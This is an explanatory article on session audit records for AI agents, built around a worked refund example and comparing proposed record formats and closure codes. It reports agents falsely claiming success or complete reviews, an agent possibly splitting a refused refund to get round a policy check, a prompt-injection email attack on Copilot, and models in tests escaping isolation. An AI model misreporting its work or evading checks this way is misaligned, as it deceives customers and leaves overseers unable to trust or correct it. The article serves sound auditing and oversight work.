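# Session Audit Records for AI Agents

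## What is a session audit record?

A session audit record is an account of one run of an AI agent, which the software around the agent writes when the run ends. It covers what the agent had authority to do, what it did, which of its requests the software refused, why the run ended and what work remained. Its readers are mostly people who did not watch the run, such as a customer with a complaint, a manager, an auditor or a regulator. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) gives a technical definition of the term. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is one author's proposal, not an adopted standard. Most other formats for such records are also individual proposals from 2026.

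### The parts of a session

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools that act on other systems. Its central component is a model, which takes in text and produces text. The model can only request an action, such as moving money or opening a file, and ordinary software called the harness carries it out. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state and when execution may stop.

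*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) defines an agent harness by four necessary elements: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result; an interface to tools; management of what enters and leaves the model's context; and control mechanisms that work even if the model does not follow instructions. The control mechanisms matter most for record-keeping, because a log would be weak evidence about the model if the model could decide whether to write an entry.

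A tool call is an agent's request to another program, such as a database query or a payment. Businesses already let agents make tool calls that move money. Amazon Web Services' (AWS) *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) describes agents that look up orders, process refunds and update customer records without human intervention. A year later, AWS added three more capabilities to its customer-service agents, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

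Suppose a retailer uses such an agent to process 40 refund requests. The retailer is the principal, the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. It is also the deployer, the business that uses the system in its own work. The provider is the company that developed the system and put it on the market. The retailer gives the agent a mandate, which sets the permitted actions, their limits and the expiry time. Under this mandate, the agent may refund up to 40 orders, at most $200 each, between 09:00 and 11:00, so it can pay out no more than $8,000. A session is one run of the agent, with a start, an end, a task and a grant of authority.

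Before the agent can issue a refund, the harness applies a policy check, an automatic test that allows an action, refuses it or sends it to a person. When the session closes, the agent has issued 31 refunds, the policy check has refused 2 requests above the $200 limit, and the agent has not acted on the other 7 orders.

### Why an agent's session needs limits

A shop assistant's login session in the refund system mainly saves them from typing a password at every step. AEGIS's *AIAM-1* (2026), a draft scheme for managing the identity and access of agents, gives three reasons why an agent's session has to do more. First, an agent may change its goal partway through, for example from sorting security alerts to investigating a break-in. Second, its earlier actions affect its later ones, because their results stay in the text the model works from. A misleading sentence in a customer's message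 at 09:10 could still influence a refund at 10:50. Third, an agent can run for days or weeks, longer than a person can keep paying attention.

The draft therefore bounds a session by its goal, its time window, its list of permitted capabilities and the people or organisations accountable for it. It advises against sessions longer than 24 hours without extra controls and forbids renewal, so an agent that needs more time or wider powers must request a new session. In the draft's example, a security agent is authorised to sort alerts from 08:00 to 16:00. At 14:00 it finds signs of data theft on one machine, but it is not authorised to run the deep scan it now needs. The agent closes the session and requests another, which starts at 14:05 with its own purpose and limits. Someone reading the records later can see when the purpose changed and that the change was approved.

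The refund mandate needs a stated purpose for the same reason. Without one, an agent could start searching customers' accounts for fraud at 10:15 without breaking the $200 limit or the 11:00 deadline.

AEGIS argues that agent sessions differ from human logins but does not measure the difference, and it probably overstates the contrast in goals, since shop assistants also drift from one task to another. A firmer difference is that nobody can question an agent about its work once its session ends. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out that the usual controls on software changes assume an author whom colleagues can question later. The retailer could start the same model again and ask for an explanation, but the new session would have only the records that someone supplied to it. Kainan and Hershman also recount a serious case of agents leaving their task. In July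 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got around their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Three accounts of the same session

The refund session can produce an event log, a session audit record and a report written by the agent. People often treat these as interchangeable, which causes much of the confusion about agent records.

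The event log is the step-by-step list of what happened. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines the general form, an *audit log*, as a chronological record of system activities. Its entry for *audit trail* adds that the record should let a reader reconstruct a sequence of activities from beginning to result. For the refund session, a good log has an entry for every order lookup, refund request, policy check decision and reply from the payment system.

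The session audit record is the summary and index that the software writes when the session closes. It points to entries in the log. In Sato's design, the component that enforces the rules generates and signs this summary automatically, and neither the agent nor any person may suppress it. Kainan and Hershman similarly distinguish each session's log from a signed statement that lists the result, the accountable owner, and the start and end times. Their statement covers a finished piece of work, such as a change to a program, so one statement may cover several sessions.

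This summary is useful even when the log is complete, because the 7 untouched orders may have no log entries. A reader can find them only by comparing the queue with the log, and a closing record can state the result. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another Internet-Draft, describes a related weakness in ordinary logs, which often capture isolated events without consistently representing what the user wanted, who delegated the work and how the authority changed. For example, a reader would find it hard to judge a log entry for a $180 refund without also seeing the mandate.

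A session audit record covers the whole session, but the term can mislead readers who come from computer security. *Terminology*, from an older logging project at the US research organisation MITRE, uses "audit record" to mean a single log entry.

The agent's own report is the model's final message, such as one telling the retailer that all the refunds are complete. It is the easiest of the three to read and the least reliable. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a program compared the final state of the system with the state the task required. In one failure, the agent announced a refund of $686 to the customer's card, but the database held no record of it. Of the 895 retail conversations that failed, 47 percent ended with a false claim of success like this one, which is about one in ten of all the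 retail conversations. Advani sorted the failures by matching phrases in the closing messages. This method is rough, but human labels agreed with it in 91.5 percent of a sample of 200.

Advani also asked other language models to read the conversations and judge whether the agent had finished. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no arrangement scored above 0.65, because the judges took confident closing language as a sign of completion. A retailer therefore cannot correct the agent's report just by having a second model read the conversation. False claims were far rarer in telephone-support tasks, at 3 percent of failures. In those tasks, the simulated customer could check the outcome independently. Advani suggests that this may explain the difference but wants more test settings before drawing that conclusion.

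The models in that study date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones have the same problem on a different kind of task. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files and used the recorded tool calls to see which files they had opened. Even though one distinctive line from a file counted as opening it, agents missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, the agent misleadingly claimed a full review or left the gap out of its report. The rates may not carry over to refund work, but the researchers' method of catching false reports by comparing them with the log does.

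A false report can also follow a series of successful steps. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported that it was done. But the requested change depended on a different place from the one where the agent had uploaded them, so the delivery was unfinished. In the refund session, the equivalent would be the payment system accepting a payment request for the wrong order.

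Accounts of a session differ in when they were created and who wrote them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the configuration before a run, the steps recorded during it, and the record of the finished run. The configuration can establish only what the agent could do, so a mandate with a $200 limit does not prove that every refund stayed within that limit. A reader's trust in an account depends on who wrote it and who could change it. The agent writes its own report, the harness can write the log, and the payment company keeps separate records of the money.

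### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Session audit records help make agent systems accountable. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing means reconstructing behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly treats auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's actions during and after execution. It makes developers responsible for building the logging system and deployers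 responsible for configuring it for each use.

Nian and colleagues break an audit into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Their example shows why context matters. An agent sends an email after a policy check has blocked an earlier version, and an auditor who sees only the sent email cannot tell whether the agent complied with the policy or got around it by retrying. The same problem applies to the 2 refused refunds. If one request was for $260, the agent might afterwards have paid the customer $130 twice, and each payment would look proper on its own.

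The same paper allows three outcomes when an auditor tests an action against a rule: the action complied, it violated the rule, or the record does not permit a decision. If the log omits even one field that a rule depends on, every test of that rule ends in the third outcome, however many events the log contains. For example, if a log listed all 31 refunds but not their amounts, an auditor could not tell whether any of them exceeded the $200 limit.

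These definitions concern evidence and what an auditor can conclude from it. Political theory has an older and more demanding idea of accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is a person or body. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens holds that transparency alone is not enough, since publishing information does not oblige anyone to examine it. The possibility of consequences, even if nobody imposes them, separates being held to account from merely supplying information.

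On this view the refund agent is a poor candidate for the actor, because it has no job, money or reputation to lose and its session is over. The actor has to be the retailer, or the employee who set the mandate. If a retailer kept excellent logs but no one had the power to demand them, it would be auditable in Nian and colleagues' sense but not accountable in Bovens's.

### The questions of the next day

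The morning after the session, the retailer has to answer to several parties who want different things. A customer is concerned with one order and can dispute a missing payment or shop elsewhere. The manager can withdraw the agent's authority. A regulator may be able to impose a fine, and will also ask about the retailer's legal duties.

| Who asks | Question | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Did my refund go through, and for how much? | The event log and the payment company's entry |
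| Customer | If I received nothing, did the system refuse my request or never reach it? | The log for a refusal; the session audit record for an untouched order |
| Manager | Did all 31 refunds stay within $200 and inside the two hours? | The mandate, and the amount and time of each refund |
| Manager | Did the agent try to pay either refused request in another way? | The refusals, read beside later payments to the same customers |
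| Manager | Why did the session close with 7 orders waiting, and who will handle them? | The session audit record |
| Regulator | Who gave the agent this authority, and which refund rules were in force? | The mandate and the dated version of the rules |
| Regulator | Did the agent make any payment that the log omits? | Records that the agent and its operators do not write |
| Regulator | Has anyone changed the records since the session closed? | Signatures, and copies in someone else's hands |

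The manager's question about closing is hard to answer from the outcome alone, because a missed deadline, a revocation of the agent's authority or a software crash would each leave the same 7 customers waiting. The regulator may also ask whether the employee who approved the mandate understood what it allowed. A log can record the approval, the account it came from and the time, but according to Zhao, even an auditor with every record cannot determine whether the approver understood the mandate.

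## What should the record contain?

A customer, manager or regulator can get an answer the next day only if the software recorded the right facts at the time. Sato proposes a schema for recording them, which is a list of named fields and the values each may hold. The schema appears in version 06 of an individual Internet-Draft, which is dated 26 August 2026 and expires on 27 February 2027. The "Standards Track" label on the draft's first page shows the author's aim and does not mean that the IETF has endorsed the draft.

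### An index to the log

Sato designed the record as an index, "not a duplicate of the Event Log". Its header identifies the session, the mandate, the rules in force, the opening and closing times and the reason for closing. The lists below the header cover what the agent declared it would do, what a person had to decide, what changed and which prohibitions the agent ran into. Each list item has an identifier and a few key facts, and the rest is in the log.

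A short record suits the manager, who can read one page before opening a log of well over a hundred entries. It also avoids storing the same fact in two places, where the copies might later differ. However, the record then depends on the log for details. For the refund session, it would list 31 completed refunds but not their amounts, because the schema has no field for amounts. If the retailer deleted the log, nobody could recover the amounts from the record.

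Kainan and Hershman point out that a signed summary keeps its contents even if a company has to delete or amend its logs, for instance to remove personal data. But this helps only with facts that someone put in the summary, so any fact that a likely question depends on belongs in the summary as well as in the log.

### Four formats compared

Three other proposals from 2026 structure the record differently. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines the entries of an event log, each with 12 mandatory fields. It is also an individual Internet-Draft, with version 01 dated 19 August 2026. *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a full transcript with messages, tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning. This Internet-Draft dates from February 2026 and was set to expire on 28 August 2026. Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, published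 a format in October 2026 that combines a log for each session with the signed statement about a finished piece of work. They describe the design but do not report it in operation. None of the four proposals is an adopted standard.

| Question | Sato: closing record | Sharif: log entries | Birkholz and colleagues: transcript | Kainan and Hershman: log and statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | No field | Agent and version, required | Agent program, optional | Harness required, agent optional |
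| For whom? | Only through the mandate | No field | No field | Accountable owner, required in the statement |
| Under which mandate and rules? | Mandate number and fingerprint of the rules | Rule reference, optional | No field | Policy documents, optional |
| With which model? | No field | Optional | Required | Optional |
| What went into and came out of each tool? | Left to the log | Fingerprints only | Full text | Full text, as far as the harness can record it |
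| What did the policy check refuse? | Outcome of each declared action | Outcome required, reason optional | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| Who approved it? | Type of decision, but no name | Role or pseudonym, optional | No dedicated field | Reviewers of the whole task, optional |
| How did it end? | Reason from a fixed list | Closing entry recommended, cause optional | End time, optional | Closing event, and a result in the statement |

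### Authority, rules and model

Sato identifies a session's authority by a mandate number that cannot change while the session is open. If the retailer raised the limit from $200 to $250 at 10:00, the software would have to close the session, and the agent would need a new one. A reader therefore never has to work out which limit applied to a refund at 10:15. When one session leads directly to another, for example when a person approves a request on new conditions, the later record carries the earlier record's number. The software must confirm that the earlier record exists.

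The reader can also trace this record to the principal only through the mandate number. The owner field in Kainan and Hershman's statement holds the accountable person's login or email address, so it is more useful to a reader without the mandate at hand.

Sato requires the record to contain a hash of the whole rule set, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. The fingerprint changes when someone edits the file, even if the version number stays the same. An auditor can check a copy of the refund rules by computing its fingerprint and comparing it with the one in the record.

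A missing model field matters most when an agent's behaviour changes overnight. Kainan and Hershman separate the model the harness requested from the model that answered, because a provider can offer several dated versions under one name. In their example, the harness asked for Claude Opus 4.8 and got the version dated 1 July 2026.

The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, can matter as much as the model itself. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok in May 2025 led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A log with only the model's name would not have shown this change. Sharif recommends that the first entry of each session contain a fingerprint of the configuration and a list of the available tools. The fingerprint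 would reveal such an edit if the configuration includes the system prompt.

### Attempts, refusals and approvals

Suppose the retailer also has a rule that refunds over $100 need prior approval, and that 12 of the 31 refunds were over $100. Under Sato's scheme, the agent declares what it intends to do before it acts. The closing record would list 33 declarations: 19 that the policy check allowed, 12 that it sent to a person and 2 that it refused. The 7 untouched orders would not appear.

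Readers need to know the reason for each refusal. Sato requires every refusal in the log to point to the rule behind it, and the closing record counts those that don't. Sharif provides nine standard reasons, such as a missing permission or a revoked agent, but makes them optional.

Each entry should also show whether it was written before or after the action. The first version of Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* draft, from March 2026, had no field for this. Developers who built on that version pointed out that a log written entirely afterwards could satisfy the format without proving that a policy check had stopped anything. Version 01 therefore labels each entry as before, during or after the action, and requires the entry for a refused decision to come before the action.

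For approvals, Sato's record gives the type of decision and the number of seconds it took. The time is useful because a manager who approved 12 refunds in two seconds each probably did not read the cases. But the record also needs a name or staff number, because a rule may reserve approval to certain people. Sharif suggests a role or pseudonym instead of a real name, which works as long as the retailer can trace it to a person. Sato's design also treats human decisions as exceptional and raises an alert when a session has three or more, so the retailer's ordinary approval rule would set one off every day.

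### What changed and how it ended

Sato's record lists each change with the previous state, the new state, the action and the time. A refund might go from "pending" to "paid" at 09:14. A customer could not learn from that entry how much the retailer had paid.

Sharif's worked example has a similar gap. A payment agent transfers £500, and its session produces six log entries. The format requires fingerprints in place of raw inputs and outputs, so the entry for the payment shows neither the amount nor the recipient. The £500 appears only in the entry for the decision to pay, in an optional field meant for the estimated cost of an action. A reader who already has the payment instruction can check it against the fingerprint, but nobody can recover the instruction from the fingerprint alone.

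If an agent moves money, its record should show the amount, the currency and a reference for the recipient in readable form. The payment company's transaction number is also worth recording, because it lets a reader check the retailer's account against the payment company's independent record.

Sato describes the end of a session with a reason for closing and a one-word overall decision: allow, deny, escalate or suspend. None of these words fits the refund session. "Allow" requires that the software authorised every action, but it refused two. "Deny" applies when a refusal ends the session, "escalate" when a person still has to decide, and "suspend" when a prohibition halts the session. Because the software takes the word from the last relevant log entry, it might well write "allow", and anyone who read only the header would miss both refusals. Counts of paid, refused and untouched orders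 are safer than a single word. The schema also has no general list of unfinished work, which the record needs to cover the 7 customers still waiting.

One-word results can mislead in other formats too. In an invented example from Kainan and Hershman, a customer asks for a refund after 20 days. The agent applies a 14-day policy and refuses, and the statement gives the result as "COMPLETED". The word means that the agent resolved the case, but a hurried reader could think the customer got the refund.

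### When one missing field defeats a rule

Nian and colleagues offer a way to measure whether a record's fields are sufficient. Each of their five audit questions corresponds to one dimension of auditability, and each dimension has two measures.

Suppose the refund log records the 31 refunds and the 2 refusals but not the 12 approvals, so it covers 33 of the 45 relevant actions. Each entry gives the order, amount, time, result, agent and mandate. The auditor wants to test three rules: the $200 limit, the two-hour window and the approval rule.

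| Dimension | Measures | Refund log without approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the needed fields present for each recorded action | 33 of 45 actions (73 percent), with all their fields |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of the session's phases in the record; total length of the missing phases | All 12 approval phases missing, at one step each |
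| Policy checkability | Share of rules that the record can decide; delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it | 2 of 3 rules |
| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain from the component that acted back to the principal; average length of the recovered chain | 21 of 45 actions (47 percent): the 19 smaller refunds and the 2 refusals |
| Evidence integrity | Protection against changes, on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (signed); time needed to check it | Depends on how the retailer stores the log |

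Nian and colleagues call a session auditable if seven of these ten measures reach thresholds that suit the deployment. The other three, which concern delay, chain length and checking time, describe the quality of an audit and the effort it takes. They don't say where to set the thresholds. An average can also mislead. Coverage here is 73 percent, but the missing 27 percent includes all the evidence about one rule.

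They also prove that one missing field can make a rule undecidable. Let F be the set of fields that a rule requires, and let S be the steps of the session that could supply them. If some field in F is absent from the record of every step in S, the rule's result is ⊥, the symbol for "undecidable". This follows from the definition, since a rule is decidable only if the recorded fields together include every field in F.

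To test the approval rule, an auditor needs to know the amount and time of each refund, who approved it and when. The log has the amount and time of each refund, but no entry includes an approver, so the auditor can't determine from the log whether the rule was followed. The auditor might find the approvals in the manager's email, but the verdict would then rest on evidence from outside the record.

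The proposition is slightly too strict for a conditional rule like this one, because such a rule doesn't always need the same fields. The 19 refunds of $100 or less comply whether or not anyone approved them, so the auditor can clear them from the amounts alone, and only the other 12 remain undecided. If every refund that morning had been $100 or less, a log without an approver field would have been enough.

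An empty field is also different from a missing one. If the harness always writes an approver field, and enters "none" when nobody has approved the refund, the auditor can prove that a $150 refund marked "none" is a violation. Without the field, the auditor can't tell whether the refund was proper. Nian and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in their measure of lifecycle coverage, which cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicit entries for the start and end of each phase, but regard the measurement problem as open.

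All of this applies only to rules that a program can check. If a rule said the agent must treat upset customers fairly, a person would have to judge whether it had, whatever fields the log contained.

### Do agent systems record enough today?

Nian and colleagues argue that most deployed agent systems could not pass such an audit, but their measurements of existing software are indirect. They scanned six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, with Agent Audit, a program that looks for security weaknesses in source code without running it. The scan produced 617 findings, 269 of them rated critical. In 64 percent of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. The researchers reason that a tool with unchecked inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions, so projects that fail basic security tests are unlikely to meet the harder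 demands of an audit.

The researchers describe the findings as security measurements rather than direct measures of auditability, and the two are only loosely connected. For example, a tool that runs any command the model writes is dangerous even if the harness logs every command, while a well-protected tool may log nothing.

The total of 617 findings also needs careful interpretation, since only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the researchers scanned another project, OpenClaw, with a later version of the scanner, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as probable false alarms. Most of those came from privileges that OpenClaw deliberately grants to its extensions. The same research group developed the scanner and examined no commercial systems. Counting the log fields in the same six projects would better answer the question.

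The group also directly measured the delay that recording adds. It built a checkpoint between the model and its tools that recorded each call's name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision. Over 1,000 calls, the checkpoint added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so speed is a poor reason to leave these fields out. The checkpoint's record of responsibility was less complete, because it showed which component made a call but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

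### How much of the session to keep

Storage and privacy are reasons to record less, and people who design these systems disagree about how much an investigator needs. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools. They mention user prompts, the model's reasoning and browser history as useful evidence. They argue that an incident may result from the system's design, from the information and tools the agent encountered during the task, or from how the agent interpreted them, and that each possibility needs different evidence. They also separate what belongs in an incident report from what a company should retain and show to investigators on request, so keeping a full transcript does not mean publishing it.

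Coder's *Auditing AI Sessions* describes a commercial product that records less. Coder makes software for managing programmers' working environments, and its gateway intercepts traffic between coding agents and model providers. The gateway stores the last user prompt, the amount of text processed, the agent's tool calls and, where available, the model's reasoning. It does not store tool responses, which Coder says can be very large and are generally less valuable to an auditor than the requests, though the company plans to support storing them. It also discards the model's ordinary text because, according to Coder, text alone cannot affect external systems.

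A record that omits tool responses can hide the cause of an incident. Ezell and colleagues cite an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which testers placed malicious instructions in an email and extracted a user's sensitive information. An agent that opens an email through a tool receives such instructions in the tool's response. An investigator who had only the tool requests would see the agent fetch the email and later send out the data, but would not see the instructions that led it to do so. The model's stored reasoning might or might not mention them.

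The missing information is harder to notice in Kainan and Hershman's refund case. Their format has an event for the result of a tool call, but the example log contains only the request to look up order 44119. The customer had written that 20 days had passed, and a reader cannot tell whether the agent got that figure from the order or from the customer. If the order was actually 10 days old, the refusal was wrong, and the log would not show the mistake.

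Coder's reason for discarding the model's text is stronger for coding agents, which do their damage through tool calls, than for agents that deal with customers. The false $686 refund in Advani's study existed only in the agent's text, and the customer had good reason to rely on it. A log without the agent's closing message could show that no payment was made, but not that the agent had promised one.

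A full transcript, as in Birkholz and colleagues, would keep the email, the order date and the false promise, but a reader would have to search for them. It has no standard field for a policy decision, so an auditor might have to infer the 2 refusals from error messages. A long transcript of customer conversations also exposes far more personal information than a list of refunds.

Sharif's fingerprints avoid most of that exposure and take up little space. An entry with optional fields is about 800 to 2,000 bytes long, however large the tool's response was, so 10,000 entries a day come to roughly 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year. But an investigator who wants to know what the response contained needs the original. The draft allows a company to keep originals in a separate system, linked by entry number, but if the company deletes them, no one can recover them from the fingerprints.

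The retailer can record some parts of a session in more detail than others. The log should keep the order date, the amount the customer paid and the payment company's reply from the tool responses in readable form, because they are short and several rules depend on them. It should also keep the customer's messages and the agent's replies, with tighter limits on who can open them. It can leave out bulky material that doesn't affect any decision, such as the product descriptions returned with every order.

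### A record for the refund session

The invented record below uses Sato's fields where they exist and adds others that the retailer's readers would need. The example assumes the session closed because the mandate expired at 11:00.

| Field | Entry | In Sato's schema? |
|---|---|---|
| Session | R-1203, 3 December 2026; opened 09:00, closed 11:00 | Yes |
| Principal and owner | The retailer; head of customer service | No |
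| Agent and harness | Refund agent 5.3; harness 1.8 | No |
| Model and instructions | Model version of 1 October 2026; fingerprint of the standing instructions | No |
| Mandate | M-118: up to 40 refunds, at most $200 each, 09:00 to 11:00 | Number only |
| Rules in force | Refund rules, version 14, with fingerprint | Yes |
| Requests | 33: 19 allowed, 12 sent to a person, 2 refused | Yes, as a list |
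| Approvals | 12, all by the shift manager (staff number 07), each before payment | Decision and time taken, but no name |
| Refusals | Order 1017, $260; order 1029, $235; both above the $200 limit; no later payment to either customer | Refusals, but no amounts |
| Money paid | 31 refunds, $2,740 in total: 19 of $100 or less ($988) and 12 above $100 ($1,752); payment company's transaction number logged for each | Changes of state, but no amounts |
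| Reason for closing | Mandate expired | Yes |
| Work left | 7 orders untouched and 2 refused; all 9 passed to the customer service team | No |
| Event log | 144 entries: 33 lookups, 33 requests, 33 policy decisions, 12 approvals, 31 payment replies, 1 opening and 1 closing entry | Link through the session number |

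## How should the reason for closing a session be recorded?

The software records why a session ended by saving a closure reason from a fixed list. The refund session closed because its mandate expired at 11:00, and the retailer needs to know that before it deals with the 7 untouched orders. After an expiry, it can open a new session for them. After a crash, it first has to find out whether the last payment went through, because a second attempt might pay the customer twice. After a revocation, it should not restart the agent until someone knows what went wrong. The fixed list also lets a manager count how many sessions ended in each way last month without opening any logs.

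### Existing lists

Network engineers have used such lists for more than 25 years. *RADIUS Accounting* (Rigney, 2000) defines 18 causes for the end of a network connection. RADIUS is a protocol that network equipment uses to report who connected and for how long. The list has separate codes for a user logging out, an administrator resetting the connection, a connection reaching its maximum length, and a connection sitting idle. It has no code for success because a network connection has no goal.

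AEGIS ends an agent's session at the first of four events: the agent signals that it has achieved the goal, the time runs out, all the permitted capabilities have lapsed, or an authorised party revokes the session. Its status field has only three values for a closed session: completed, expired and revoked. The field has no separate value for a session whose capabilities have all lapsed or for one that crashed. AEGIS also requires a termination record with a reason. An implementer could put the missing detail there, but the draft gives no further list of reasons.

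Sato's draft has six codes for why a session closed: normal completion, a decision to terminate, mandate expiry, session timeout, error and suspension by policy. The draft treats revocation as a separate event that occurs when a session closes with the reason "MANDATE_REVOKED", but that value is not among the six codes. Anyone following the draft would have to give a revoked session the wrong code or break the format. The revocation could still appear in an optional list of authority events further down the record.

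Working agent systems use other lists. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines the task states for Agent2Agent, a protocol agents use to pass tasks to one another, and its *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists four of them as final: completed, failed, canceled and rejected. Anthropic's *stop reasons* covers a toolkit for building agents on Claude models, in which a run returns either "success" or one of four errors.

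| Ending | AEGIS | Sato | Agent2Agent | Anthropic's toolkit | RADIUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal achieved | Completed | Normal completion | Completed | Success | None |
| Time ran out | Expired | Mandate expiry; session timeout | None | None | Session timeout; idle timeout |
| Budget ran out | None | None | None | Turn limit; spending limit | None |
| A person or system stopped it | Revoked | Decision to terminate; no code for revocation | Canceled | None | User request; administrator reset |
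| Policy ended it | None | Suspension by policy | Rejected is the nearest | None | None |
| Error | None | Error | Failed | Error during execution; too many failed attempts at the required output format | Several, including a crash |
| Unknown | None | None | Unspecified | None | None |

The same word can also mean different things. AEGIS uses "termination" for any ending, but Anthropic's *Session operations*, which covers agents that Anthropic hosts, uses "terminated" for a session ended by an unrecoverable error. A hosted agent that finishes its work returns to "idle", the status it had before it started. Apache Airflow's *Source code for airflow.providers.anthropic.hooks.anthropic*, which connects these agents to a job scheduler, therefore stops waiting when the status is either "idle" or "terminated".

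Some statuses describe a paused session rather than a closed one. OpenAI uses "requires_action" for a session that cannot continue until the customer's software acts, and Agent2Agent has a similar state for missing user input. If the session expired at 11:00 while the refund agent was waiting for the manager's approval, the closure reason would be expiry, and the pending approval would be listed with the unfinished work.

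A retailer that uses products from several companies has to translate their codes into one list. It should also keep the original codes, since a translation can be wrong. Qoder, which makes a coding agent, warns that later versions may add result codes and advises developers to record any code their software does not recognise. In Qoder's documentation, "success" means only that the agent completed its turn.

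### Goal achieved

An agent can complete a turn without achieving its goal. The refund goal is met when each of the 40 customers has either the right refund or a proper refusal. The harness can read a clock or receive a revocation, but it cannot directly observe whether that goal has been met. AEGIS relies on the agent to signal success, so "goal achieved" is the least reliable code on the list.

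In its example of the security agent, AEGIS marks the alert-sorting session "completed" because the agent had found signs of a breach. A manager who counted completed sessions would include this one, even though the agent stopped sorting alerts two hours early.

A second experiment by Advani comes closest to testing a closure code. It used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for tasks such as shopping and payments, in which an agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Separate programs then test whether the apps are in the right state. Of 1,879 failed runs with a status, 1,425 (75.8 percent) had the status "success". All 1,879 came from two agent designs that sometimes reported failure. Advani excluded two other designs because they wrote "success" every time they finished, and also excluded 3,120 runs in which the agent wrote no status. The models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3,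 are now old, so the rate may not apply to current ones, but a design that always writes "success" would make the field useless with any model.

Agents have also made false reports in recent real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* compared 435 reports from programmers' sessions with records of the work, and found that 37 percent contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. It separately classified 339 claims from disputes in which a user had objected and the agent had admitted the problem. Of these claims, 69 percent overstated success. In one dispute, the agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on was for an older version, and the new version had not started.

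Most of these studies start from failures and count how many came with a false claim of success. Someone reading a record needs to know how likely it is that a "goal achieved" code is wrong. Advani's retail conversations, with 3,134 real successes and about 421 false claims of success, allow a rough estimate. If every successful conversation also ended with a claim of success, about 12 percent of such claims were false. If some did not, the share was higher.

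For the file reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied, the same calculation gives a much worse result. Agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a full review in 409. Even if all 366 complete runs included a claim of completeness, more than half of the claims were false. The researchers chose laborious reviews because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so a retailer would have to measure the error rate on its own refunds.

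An agent's admission of failure appears to be more reliable than a claim of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on building and improving other agents, and compared their final reports with their recorded actions, the delivered files and the feedback they received. The evidence contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but they support recording "not finished" on the agent's word and requiring a check before recording "finished".

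Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may explain the imbalance, because a grader who sees only the final report may prefer confidence to an admission of a gap, though they did not test this. They found that more capable models within the same family were no less likely to mislead after an incomplete review, so the retailer should not expect an upgrade to make the check unnecessary.

The best check uses evidence that the agent did not write. For refunds, a program can compare the queue of orders with the payment company's list of completed payments. The record should then give the agent's claim, the program or person that checked it, the time and the result. If nobody has checked the claim, the entry should be "claimed, not checked". If the check fails, staff should reopen the affected orders.

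Another model can help if it has the right material and instructions. The study of coding agents' reports also introduced FaithDetector, which uses a model to compare each claim in a report with the recorded work. It found 87 percent of the false or unsupported claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were indeed false or unsupported. The same model found only 60 percent when the researchers simply asked it to look for them. Advani's judges did far worse, but they were older models and had to assess a whole task at once. FaithDetector still depends on the records being accurate. If the payment system replied "paid" but no money moved, the report would match the log even though both were wrong.

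A simple program can choose which sessions to check in full. Advani trained one on word patterns in conversations with known outcomes. Flagging the most suspicious 10 percent of conversations caught 72 percent of the false successes, but half of the flags were false alarms.

### Time and budget limits

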